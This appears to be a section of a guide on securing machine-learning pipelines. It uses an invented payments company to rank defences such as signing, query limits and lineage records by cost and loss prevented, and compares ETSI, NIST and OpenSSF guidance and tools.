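| Evasion by fraudsters | 180,000 |

The team is considering four defences.

| Defence | Cost per year | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Signing and verifying artefacts | 40,000 | Cuts tampering losses by 70% |
| Query limits with human review | 50,000 | Cuts evasion losses by 50% |
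| Lineage records with rollback | 30,000 | Cuts poisoning losses by 50% and tampering losses by 20% |
| Adversarial training | 120,000 | Cuts evasion losses by 30% |

For each defence, the team divides the loss the defence would prevent by its cost. A result above 1 means the defence saves more than it costs. Two defences cannot both prevent the same loss, so after picking the defence with the highest result, the team recalculates the others using the losses that remain before choosing again.

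| Defence | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | **3.5** | | | |
| Query limits with review | 1.8 | **1.8** | | |
| Lineage with rollback | 2.17 | 1.23 | **1.23** | |
| Adversarial training | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Signing comes first because it avoids 140,000 in losses at a cost of 40,000. Query limits then rank above lineage, because signing reduces what lineage can save. Without signing, lineage would save 65,000, or 2.17 times its cost, compared with 1.8 times for query limits. But 40,000 of that 65,000 comes from undoing tampering, and signing cuts tampering losses to 60,000, of which lineage can save only 12,000. Adding the 25,000 it saves from poisoning, lineage now saves 1.23 times its cost.

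The first three defences cost 120,000 a year and reduce the expected loss from 430,000 to 163,000. Adversarial training would cost another 120,000 but save only 27,000 once query limits have halved the evasion losses to 90,000, so the team leaves it out. It would pay for itself only if evasion cost the company at least 800,000 a year before query limits.

A pipeline control comes first, a system-level control (query limits) second and another pipeline control (lineage) third, so the order does not follow the three families of defence. Completing all the pipeline controls first would have put lineage ahead of query limits and delayed the larger saving.

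### When tampering is less likely

Suppose the company already has separate accounts for each service, accepts only weights-only model files and pins its packages. The team might then estimate the chance of successful tampering at 2% a year instead of 10%. The expected loss from tampering falls to 40,000, and everything else stays the same.

| Defence | Result with 10% chance of tampering | Result with 2% chance of tampering |
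|---|---|---|
| Signing | 3.5 (first) | 0.56 (not worth buying) |
| Query limits with review | 1.8 (second) | 1.8 (first) |
| Lineage with rollback | 1.23 (third) | 1.1 (second) |
| Adversarial training | 0.23 (not worth buying) | 0.23 (not worth buying) |

Query limits now come first. Signing would cost 40,000 but save at most 28,000, and only 22,400 once lineage is in place. The company's earlier spending on its pipeline made signing a poor investment, because an organisation usually gains less from adding security when its ordinary security is already good.

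NIST assumes that anyone using its overlays already has ordinary controls in place. A company that does may well find that its next most valuable defence is outside the pipeline. Without those controls, the chance of tampering may be nearer 10%, and the company should probably fix the pipeline first.

### What the calculation leaves out

#### Dependencies between defences

The calculation treats each cost as separate, but defences often share equipment. Suppose signing and lineage both need a model registry, which accounts for 20,000 of each quoted price but only has to be bought once. With a 10% chance of tampering, the team buys signing first. Lineage then costs only 10,000 more and saves 37,000, so its savings per unit of cost rise from 1.23 to 3.7 and it moves ahead of query limits.

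A defence that the team had rejected can become worth buying once the team has bought a component it shares with another defence. With a 2% chance of tampering, the team buys query limits and then lineage, which includes the registry. Signing then costs only 20,000 more and saves 22,400, so it is just worth buying. When several valuable defences need the same platform, that can be a reason to prioritise it. The team should compare the group's total savings with its total cost, because the platform may prevent little by itself.

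Some defences also depend on others. Rollback is less useful against tampering if nobody can tell whether the stored versions are genuine, so the 20% estimate for lineage may be too high without signing. Other defences interfere with each other, as adversarial training and pruning did in the experiments on small image models. Four options give 16 possible combinations, so a team can list them all in a spreadsheet, adjust the figures for any pairs that help or hinder each other, and compare the totals.

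#### Uncertain probabilities

The team probably knows its evasion losses fairly well, because customers report fraud that the model missed. The chance of tampering is much harder to estimate if it has never happened to the company. An annual chance of 10% means about once in 10 years and 2% means about once in 50, and few companies have the records to tell these apart.

CORTEX accounts for uncertainty by recalculating each score 10,000 times with slightly different inputs, but it varies likelihood and impact by only 10% either way. The fraud team's two estimates of tampering differ by a factor of five, so varying either by 10% would make the score look more precise than it is.

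It may be easier to work out how likely tampering would have to be to change the decision. With the original costs, signing is worth buying if the chance of tampering is above about 3.6% a year (once in 28 years), and it should come first if the chance is above about 5.1% (once in 20 years). The team then only has to judge whether the chance is above or below each threshold. If it cannot, it could pay testers to attack the pipeline before committing 40,000 every year.

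Errors in the estimates for the other threats can also change the decision. In the original example, lineage costs 30,000 and saves 37,000, assuming that poisoned feedback costs the company 50,000 a year. If that loss is actually below 36,000, lineage no longer pays for itself. Query limits leave more room for error in the estimates.

Average losses can also understate the risk of a disaster. The company's average loss from tampering is 200,000, but it will lose nothing in most years and 2,000,000 in a bad one. A large bank could absorb that, but a small company might go bankrupt. The small company could reasonably buy signing even if the chance of tampering were only 2%, just as people buy insurance that costs more than they expect to claim.

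#### Attackers who adapt

The estimated effects assume that attackers don't change their tactics. If fraudsters find ways around the query limits, so that the limits cut evasion losses by 20% instead of 50%, the limits would save 36,000 but cost 50,000. They have to cut evasion losses by at least 28% to break even.

Attackers can also switch targets. If signing makes the model too hard to replace, a criminal group may start sending false customer feedback, and the poisoning loss could rise above 50,000. Adding up the savings from each defence would then overstate how much safer the company is.

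The team can limit this problem by taking its estimates from adaptive tests and repeating the calculation whenever its losses change. It should also give more weight to defences it can adjust quickly. A query limit takes minutes to change, while retraining a model to resist a new kind of evasion may take weeks.

#### Legal duties and harm to other people

A company may have to install a defence that costs more than it is expected to save. For example, if a customer's contract requires compliance with the ETSI standard, the company has to track its assets and make its system withstand adversarial attacks. It should set aside money for its legal and contractual duties first, then rank the remaining options. Comparing costs and savings is still useful for choosing how to meet a duty that doesn't specify a method. The payments company, for example, could try to meet ETSI's requirement on adversarial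 attacks with query limits and review instead of adversarial training.

The figures also include only the company's own losses. If customers bear part of the cost of fraud, the harm from evasion is higher than 180,000. If adversarial training makes the model block more genuine payments, some customers will be unable to pay their rent on time, and that harm counts against the defence even if none of them complains. A team that wants its ranking to reflect these harms has to estimate them and add them to the table, because they will not appear in the company's accounts.

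## General principles compared with recommendations that name tools

A team that has decided to adopt signing still has to find out what it involves. Published advice ranges from general aims, such as securing the supply chain, to specific programs to install. The table shows four levels of advice for one example aim, ensuring that the model in use is the one the company approved.

| Level | What it states | Example |
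|---|---|---|
| Principle | A broad aim | Know that the model in use is the approved one |
| Testable requirement | Something that an assessor can judge to be met or not met | Every released model has a published hash |
| Control | A particular safeguard, where it acts and what happens when it finds a problem | Each serving machine compares the model's hash with the approved one and refuses to load a model that does not match |
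| Named tool | A product or project that carries out the control | Sigstore, which signs files and checks signatures |

### From a principle to a program

Two of the 13 principles in ETSI's standard directly address this aim: tracking and protecting assets, and securing the supply chain. The spam filter's team can't work out what to do next from either principle alone, because the detail is in the numbered provisions under each one. The final standard has 72 provisions, of which 49 contain at least one requirement and 23 contain only recommendations. ETSI (2025) also counted 72 "trackable principles" when it announced an earlier version.

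Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for any model components they make available to others, so that recipients can verify the components. An assessor can easily check whether a hash exists and matches the file. But the provision does not apply to a spam filter that a company trains and runs itself, and it does not require recipients to compare the hashes. In both cases, only the more general provision 5.2.1-2 applies, which requires processes and tools for authenticating assets.

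The provision also does not specify where to publish the hash, but a hash stored beside the model is little use against an attacker who can replace both. OpenSSF recommends encrypting hashes or sending them by a different route from the model.

NIST's January outline lists several controls that could cover more of the aim. SI-07 concerns the integrity of software, firmware and information, and its enhancement SI-07(05) adds an automated response when an integrity check fails. SR-04 concerns provenance, and SR-11 concerns the authenticity of components. So far NIST has only proposed adding these controls to its overlay for predictive AI and has not written AI guidance for them.

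Without details on how to apply it, a control such as "Provenance" is no more specific than a principle. NIST gives such details for vulnerability scanning (RA-05). The general catalogue lets each organisation decide how often to scan, but NIST suggests scanning when the system is deployed, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. A team using SI-07 would still need similar details, such as which files to check, whether to check them before every load, and whether a failed check should stop the service.

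OpenSSF recommends that the person responsible for security testing sign a pipeline before release, and that the machines receiving signed artefacts be able to check them. For safety-critical systems, it also describes how to tie approval to a test result. The team evaluates the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that prevents tampering with the test. This produces a signed statement containing the model's identity, the test dataset and the score, so nobody can claim a score that the model did not achieve. The release system then accepts only models with a high enough score. The method depends on the quality of the test dataset, because a poisoned model could still pass if none of the test examples contained the trigger.

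OpenSSF suggests Sigstore for signatures and SLSA for records of how a model was made. Users also need a control that checks these signatures and records. In LiteLLM's October attack, for example, the build records could have exposed the malicious version, but only to users who had such a control.

### Tools matched to each stage

OpenSSF's white paper has one of the more detailed lists of tools for securing machine learning. Its summary table matches 38 tools, file formats and guides to the nine lifecycle stages. Six come from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security, and five are OpenSSF's own:

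- Sigstore signs models and other artefacts and verifies the signatures.
- Scorecard rates the security of a software project, for example by how promptly it updates the packages it uses and whether anyone reviews its code.
- Allstar enforces security settings on code repositories, such as a rule that somebody must review every change.
- SLSA is a framework, not a program. It sets levels for how trustworthy a build record is.
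- GUAC combines records from many pipelines, so that a team can find every model trained on a dataset that turns out to be malicious.

The table below shows where these five fit, with a selection of the other tools.

| Stage | OpenSSF's own tools | Other examples |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Scorecard, Allstar, SLSA, GUAC | Threat Dragon (draws diagrams of a system and its threats), Syft (lists software components) |
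| Data engineering | All five | Great Expectations and Deequ (check data against rules), DVC (keeps versions of data) |
| Experimentation | Scorecard, Allstar, SLSA, GUAC | MLflow (tracks experiments), Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (attacks and defences for testing a model) |
| Pipeline development and testing | All five | AFL++ (sends malformed inputs to find crashes), Giskard (tests for robustness, bias and privacy leaks) |
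| Continuous integration | All five | ModelScan (looks for harmful code in model files), Grype (finds packages with known vulnerabilities) |
| Continuous delivery or deployment | Sigstore, SLSA, GUAC | Jenkins and Argo CD (automate releases), Bandit (scans Python code) |
| Continuous training | Sigstore, SLSA, GUAC | Evidently and whylogs (detect changes in data), TensorFlow Privacy (trains with differential privacy) |
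| Model serving | Sigstore, SLSA | Foolbox and TextAttack (test for evasion), Garak (tests language models), LLM Guard (protects language models in use) |
| Monitoring | SLSA, GUAC | Evidently and whylogs |

OpenSSF describes the tools as examples and does not claim they are the best or only ones. Readers also need to interpret the table, which does not fully match the text. It omits Sigstore from experimentation, although the text recommends signing models at that stage. It lists Threat Dragon under both design and monitoring, but the text explains only its use in design.

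The list also mixes tools with different purposes. Jenkins and Argo CD run release pipelines, so a team has to secure them. Foolbox and TextAttack generate evasion attacks, which lets a team measure how vulnerable its model is but does not make the model safer. A team could install a tool for every stage and still have no defence against evasion.

### How the levels compare

The table gives a rough comparison of the four levels.

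| Level | How long it stays valid | Can someone check compliance? | Attacks covered | Can a small team act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Through most changes in technology | Only by judging the firm's whole approach | Potentially all | Usually only with expert help |
| Testable requirement | As long as the method it relies on works | Yes, often from documents | Those its authors foresaw | Yes, if it knows a suitable method |
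| Control | Until the system's design changes | Yes, by trying to get past it | Those that pass the point where it acts | Yes, with some engineering |
| Named tool | Until the project changes or ends | Easy to see that it is installed, harder to see that it works | Those the program can detect or block | Often the same day |

A requirement can, however, be both precise and long-lasting. Help Net Security reports that ETSI's specification for AI computing platforms prohibits remote access to root-level accounts, which have full control of a machine. An assessor can test this by trying to log in remotely, and the rule should remain useful for as long as computers have such accounts. A small team would probably rely on its cloud provider to meet this requirement.

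The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 show why general principles can stay usable longer than recommendations that name tools. ETSI's provision on hashes does not name an algorithm, so if one fails, developers can switch to another without a change to the standard. A team whose signing tool supports only the failed algorithm has to wait for an update or replace the tool.

How long advice stays current matters less than whether it addresses the right attack. A tool that verifies hashes, for example, does not protect the border service from evasion. The principle of designing a system for security covers evasion but does not help the developers prevent it.

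### Principles fit many systems but leave room for weak compliance

The main argument for general principles is that they outlast products and suit very different organisations. For example, the principle of securing the supply chain applies both to a council that buys a chatbot service and to a company that downloads model weights, although they need different controls.

Principles also let companies adopt better methods as they appear. If a standard had required the adversarial training method behind the 2018 model in the RobustBench ranking, companies would have had to keep using a method far less robust than the current leader.

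A drawback of general principles is that two firms can claim to follow the same one while doing very different things. For example, both could tell a customer that they have a supply-chain security process, even if one sends its suppliers a questionnaire once a year and the other checks the signature on every package and model it downloads.

Developers can meet even a testable requirement, such as releasing hashes, in very different ways. Suppose one developer publishes a hash of its weights beside the download link, while another publishes hashes of the weights, tokenizer, configuration and templates on a separate site. Both meet the requirement, but the second developer's hashes protect users much better.

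Vague words about timing cause the same problem. In ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which gives examples of how to meet the standard's provisions, "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk. Some of this flexibility is sensible, because a fraud model that retrains every night needs more frequent checks than one that never changes. But a customer who reads that a supplier tests its model "regularly" cannot tell how often it does so.

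### Named tools are easy to start with but cover only some threats

Small teams can often install a tool the day they read about it. A data scientist who has never heard of attacks through pickle files can still run ModelScan, and an automated check will run on every release even when the team is busy. Good tools can also prevent mistakes, as the comparison of signatures on package registries suggested.

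OpenSSF advises teams that find the choice of tools intimidating to start with the most crucial ones that are easy to integrate, and to add more sophisticated ones once the process is stable. This is reasonable, but the most crucial tool may not be easy to integrate. When the invented payments company already had a well-protected pipeline, query limits prevented the most loss for their cost. OpenSSF recommends query limits too but lists no tool for them, so a team that worked only from the list of tools could miss its best option.

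Tools tend to cover what is easy to automate. OWASP's Dependency-Check and Dependency-Track look for known vulnerabilities in software packages, which is easy to automate because a program can check each package against a public list. No such list can show whether a set of model weights contains a backdoor. OpenSSF itself judges that these tools fall short on model weights, the provenance of training data and robustness to adversarial inputs.

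Source code scanners have a similar limitation. OpenSSF expects them to find general mistakes, such as a dangerous file permission, but not a training script that doesn't put its inputs on a common scale or an evaluation script that tests too little. They may also miss an unsafe way of saving the model. A clean scan of the spam filter's code would therefore be little evidence that spammers can't get past the filter.

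Lists of tools may also reflect the interests of whoever wrote them. OpenSSF based its guide on a paper that Ericsson donated, researchers at Dell wrote much of the new material, and the foundation's own projects come first at every stage. Maruseac, one of the reviewers, co-wrote the introduction to the foundation's model signing format. These ties don't make the recommendations wrong, but people are more likely to recommend tools they know. People who build a tool also know what it can do, and because the listed tools are open source, the guide's writers have less to gain than a company selling a product.

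Lists of tools also differ in scope, so a product's absence from one does not mean that somebody tested and rejected it. OpenSSF set out to cover open source tools, while two of the three platforms Sotiropoulos names are commercial cloud services.

### Abandoned tools and unreliable scanners

A list of tools can already be out of date when it is published. OpenSSF's table, from August 2025, includes the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE had developed into ATLAS by 2021. The white paper recommends ATLAS separately, so a reader might reasonably think both are current catalogues.

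Even current guides can disagree about what a tool does. OpenSSF reports in a white paper that CycloneDX, a format for bills of materials, does not yet cover key parts of machine learning pipelines, but the paper's list of references describes the format as able to record AI components. Three months earlier, ETSI had suggested using CycloneDX to publish a signed list of everything a language model depends on. A team should therefore check a tool's current documentation before choosing or rejecting it.

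Code from research papers is often in a worse state, and *Landseer* found that much of it is missing or broken. Robustness libraries such as Foolbox, TextAttack and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox help by collecting many attacks in one maintained package, but they need continued updates to stay useful. If a library stops working with the team's version of PyTorch, the team will notice immediately. A library that still runs but lacks recent attacks is more dangerous, because a weak model may pass all its tests.

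OpenSSF's table does not show when each tool was last updated, so a team has to check. It can start with the date of the last release, but how old is too old depends on the tool. A program that compares hashes may need few changes in five years, while an attack library that has added nothing for two years is probably missing important attacks. The team should also find out whether anyone responds to reports of security flaws and how hard it would be to switch to another tool.

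A tool can also become a threat, as the Trivy scanner did for LiteLLM. Anyone who recommends a tool should include advice on running it safely.

The table that recommends ModelScan gives no rates for missed harmful files or false alarms. The research on model hubs described earlier suggests that false alarms could be the larger burden, because harmful files seem to be rare.

Suppose that 3 in every 10,000 model files are harmful, and that a scanner catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of harmless files. The analysis of running models flagged about the same share, 3 in 10,000, as suspicious. The scanner's error rates are invented, but they would be good for many kinds of test. In 100,000 files, the scanner would catch 27 of the 30 harmful ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 38 would be real, and staff who have investigated 30 false alarms in a row may not look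 closely at the next one.

Missed files are harder to measure because attackers adapt. Anyone can download an open source scanner and keep changing a harmful file until the scanner passes it. A test on old malware therefore overstates how well the scanner works against a careful attacker. To get a fairer estimate, a team could scan the harmless files in its own registry to count false alarms, then ask testers to build files that get past the scanner.

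### Examples for different organisations

To link principles to tools, ETSI's guide gives examples of how several kinds of organisation could apply each provision. The table shows its examples for the provision on releasing hashes.

| Organisation | Example |
|---|---|
| A company or council running a chatbot on another company's model | Not applicable |
| A software company that trains an open model further to detect fraud | Give clients hashes of the models they receive |
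| A developer selling access to its own large language model | Keep a hash of every version, and share it when another company hosts the model |
| A small organisation releasing an open language model | Publish hashes on the model hub, its own website and its code repository |

The last example addresses the problem of putting the hash beside the model, because a user can compare the hub's hash with the one on the developer's website.

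The council could fairly treat the provision as "not applicable", because it does not supply a model to anyone. But it still has reason to want assurance that its provider is running the model the council evaluated. The council never receives the weights, so it cannot calculate a hash and has to rely on its contract and on repeating its own tests.

Some examples are much more precise than the provisions they illustrate. ETSI suggests that a chatbot's developers meet the requirement for secure supply-chain processes by fixing critical vulnerabilities in outside components within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and low-risk ones within 30 days. A manager can easily check whether the team met those deadlines. ETSI also adjusts some examples for an organisation's size. It considers adopting a formal supply-chain standard inapplicable to small organisations and refers them instead to advice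 from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

However, organisations do not have to follow the examples, because ETSI allows them to meet the provisions in other ways. A company that takes a week to fix a critical vulnerability has therefore not necessarily broken the standard. The guide mentions tools such as Git, which tracks changes to code, but has a notice at the front that it does not recommend any products. The guide also does not explain how to verify that an organisation has met a provision, so although a small team can use it to plan its work, a customer cannot use it to settle whether a supplier has done enough.

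### Checking whether a company has met the standard

ETSI leaves that job to another document, TS 104 216, which covers assessing AI systems against the standard. The standard already referred readers to TS 104 216 in December 2025, but a techUK article carried by Wired-Gov the following month described the document as still in development.

To make the provision on hashes testable, an assessment method would have to settle questions that the wording leaves open. It would have to define "model component" so that a developer could not hash the weights and leave out the templates. It would also have to specify which hash algorithms are acceptable and whether a hash beside the download link is enough.

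An assessor could then test the result directly by downloading the model as a customer would and checking its hash against the one published on a separate site. To test the customer's side, they could change one byte of the model in the registry and see whether the serving machine refuses to load it. These tests work whether the company uses Sigstore or something else. A team can also run them itself, and repeat them whenever it replaces a tool.

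A single assessment soon goes out of date if the model keeps changing. If the payments company retrains its fraud model every week, an annual audit examines only one of about 52 versions. ETSI (2026) argues, in its announcement of another specification, TS 104 008, that point-in-time audits are no longer enough for AI systems that change through updates and retraining. The specification sets out a method for automated, continuous assessment, which is also meant to help companies monitor their systems after release, as the EU's AI Act requires.

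Some provisions are easier to check automatically than others. A program can confirm after every release that the model has a valid signature and that its hash matches the approved one. It can also run a fixed set of evasion attacks, but developers may learn to make the model resist those attacks while it remains vulnerable to others. Continuous assessment will therefore probably give stronger evidence about pipeline controls than about robustness, unless assessors keep changing the attacks and sometimes bring in people to design new ones.
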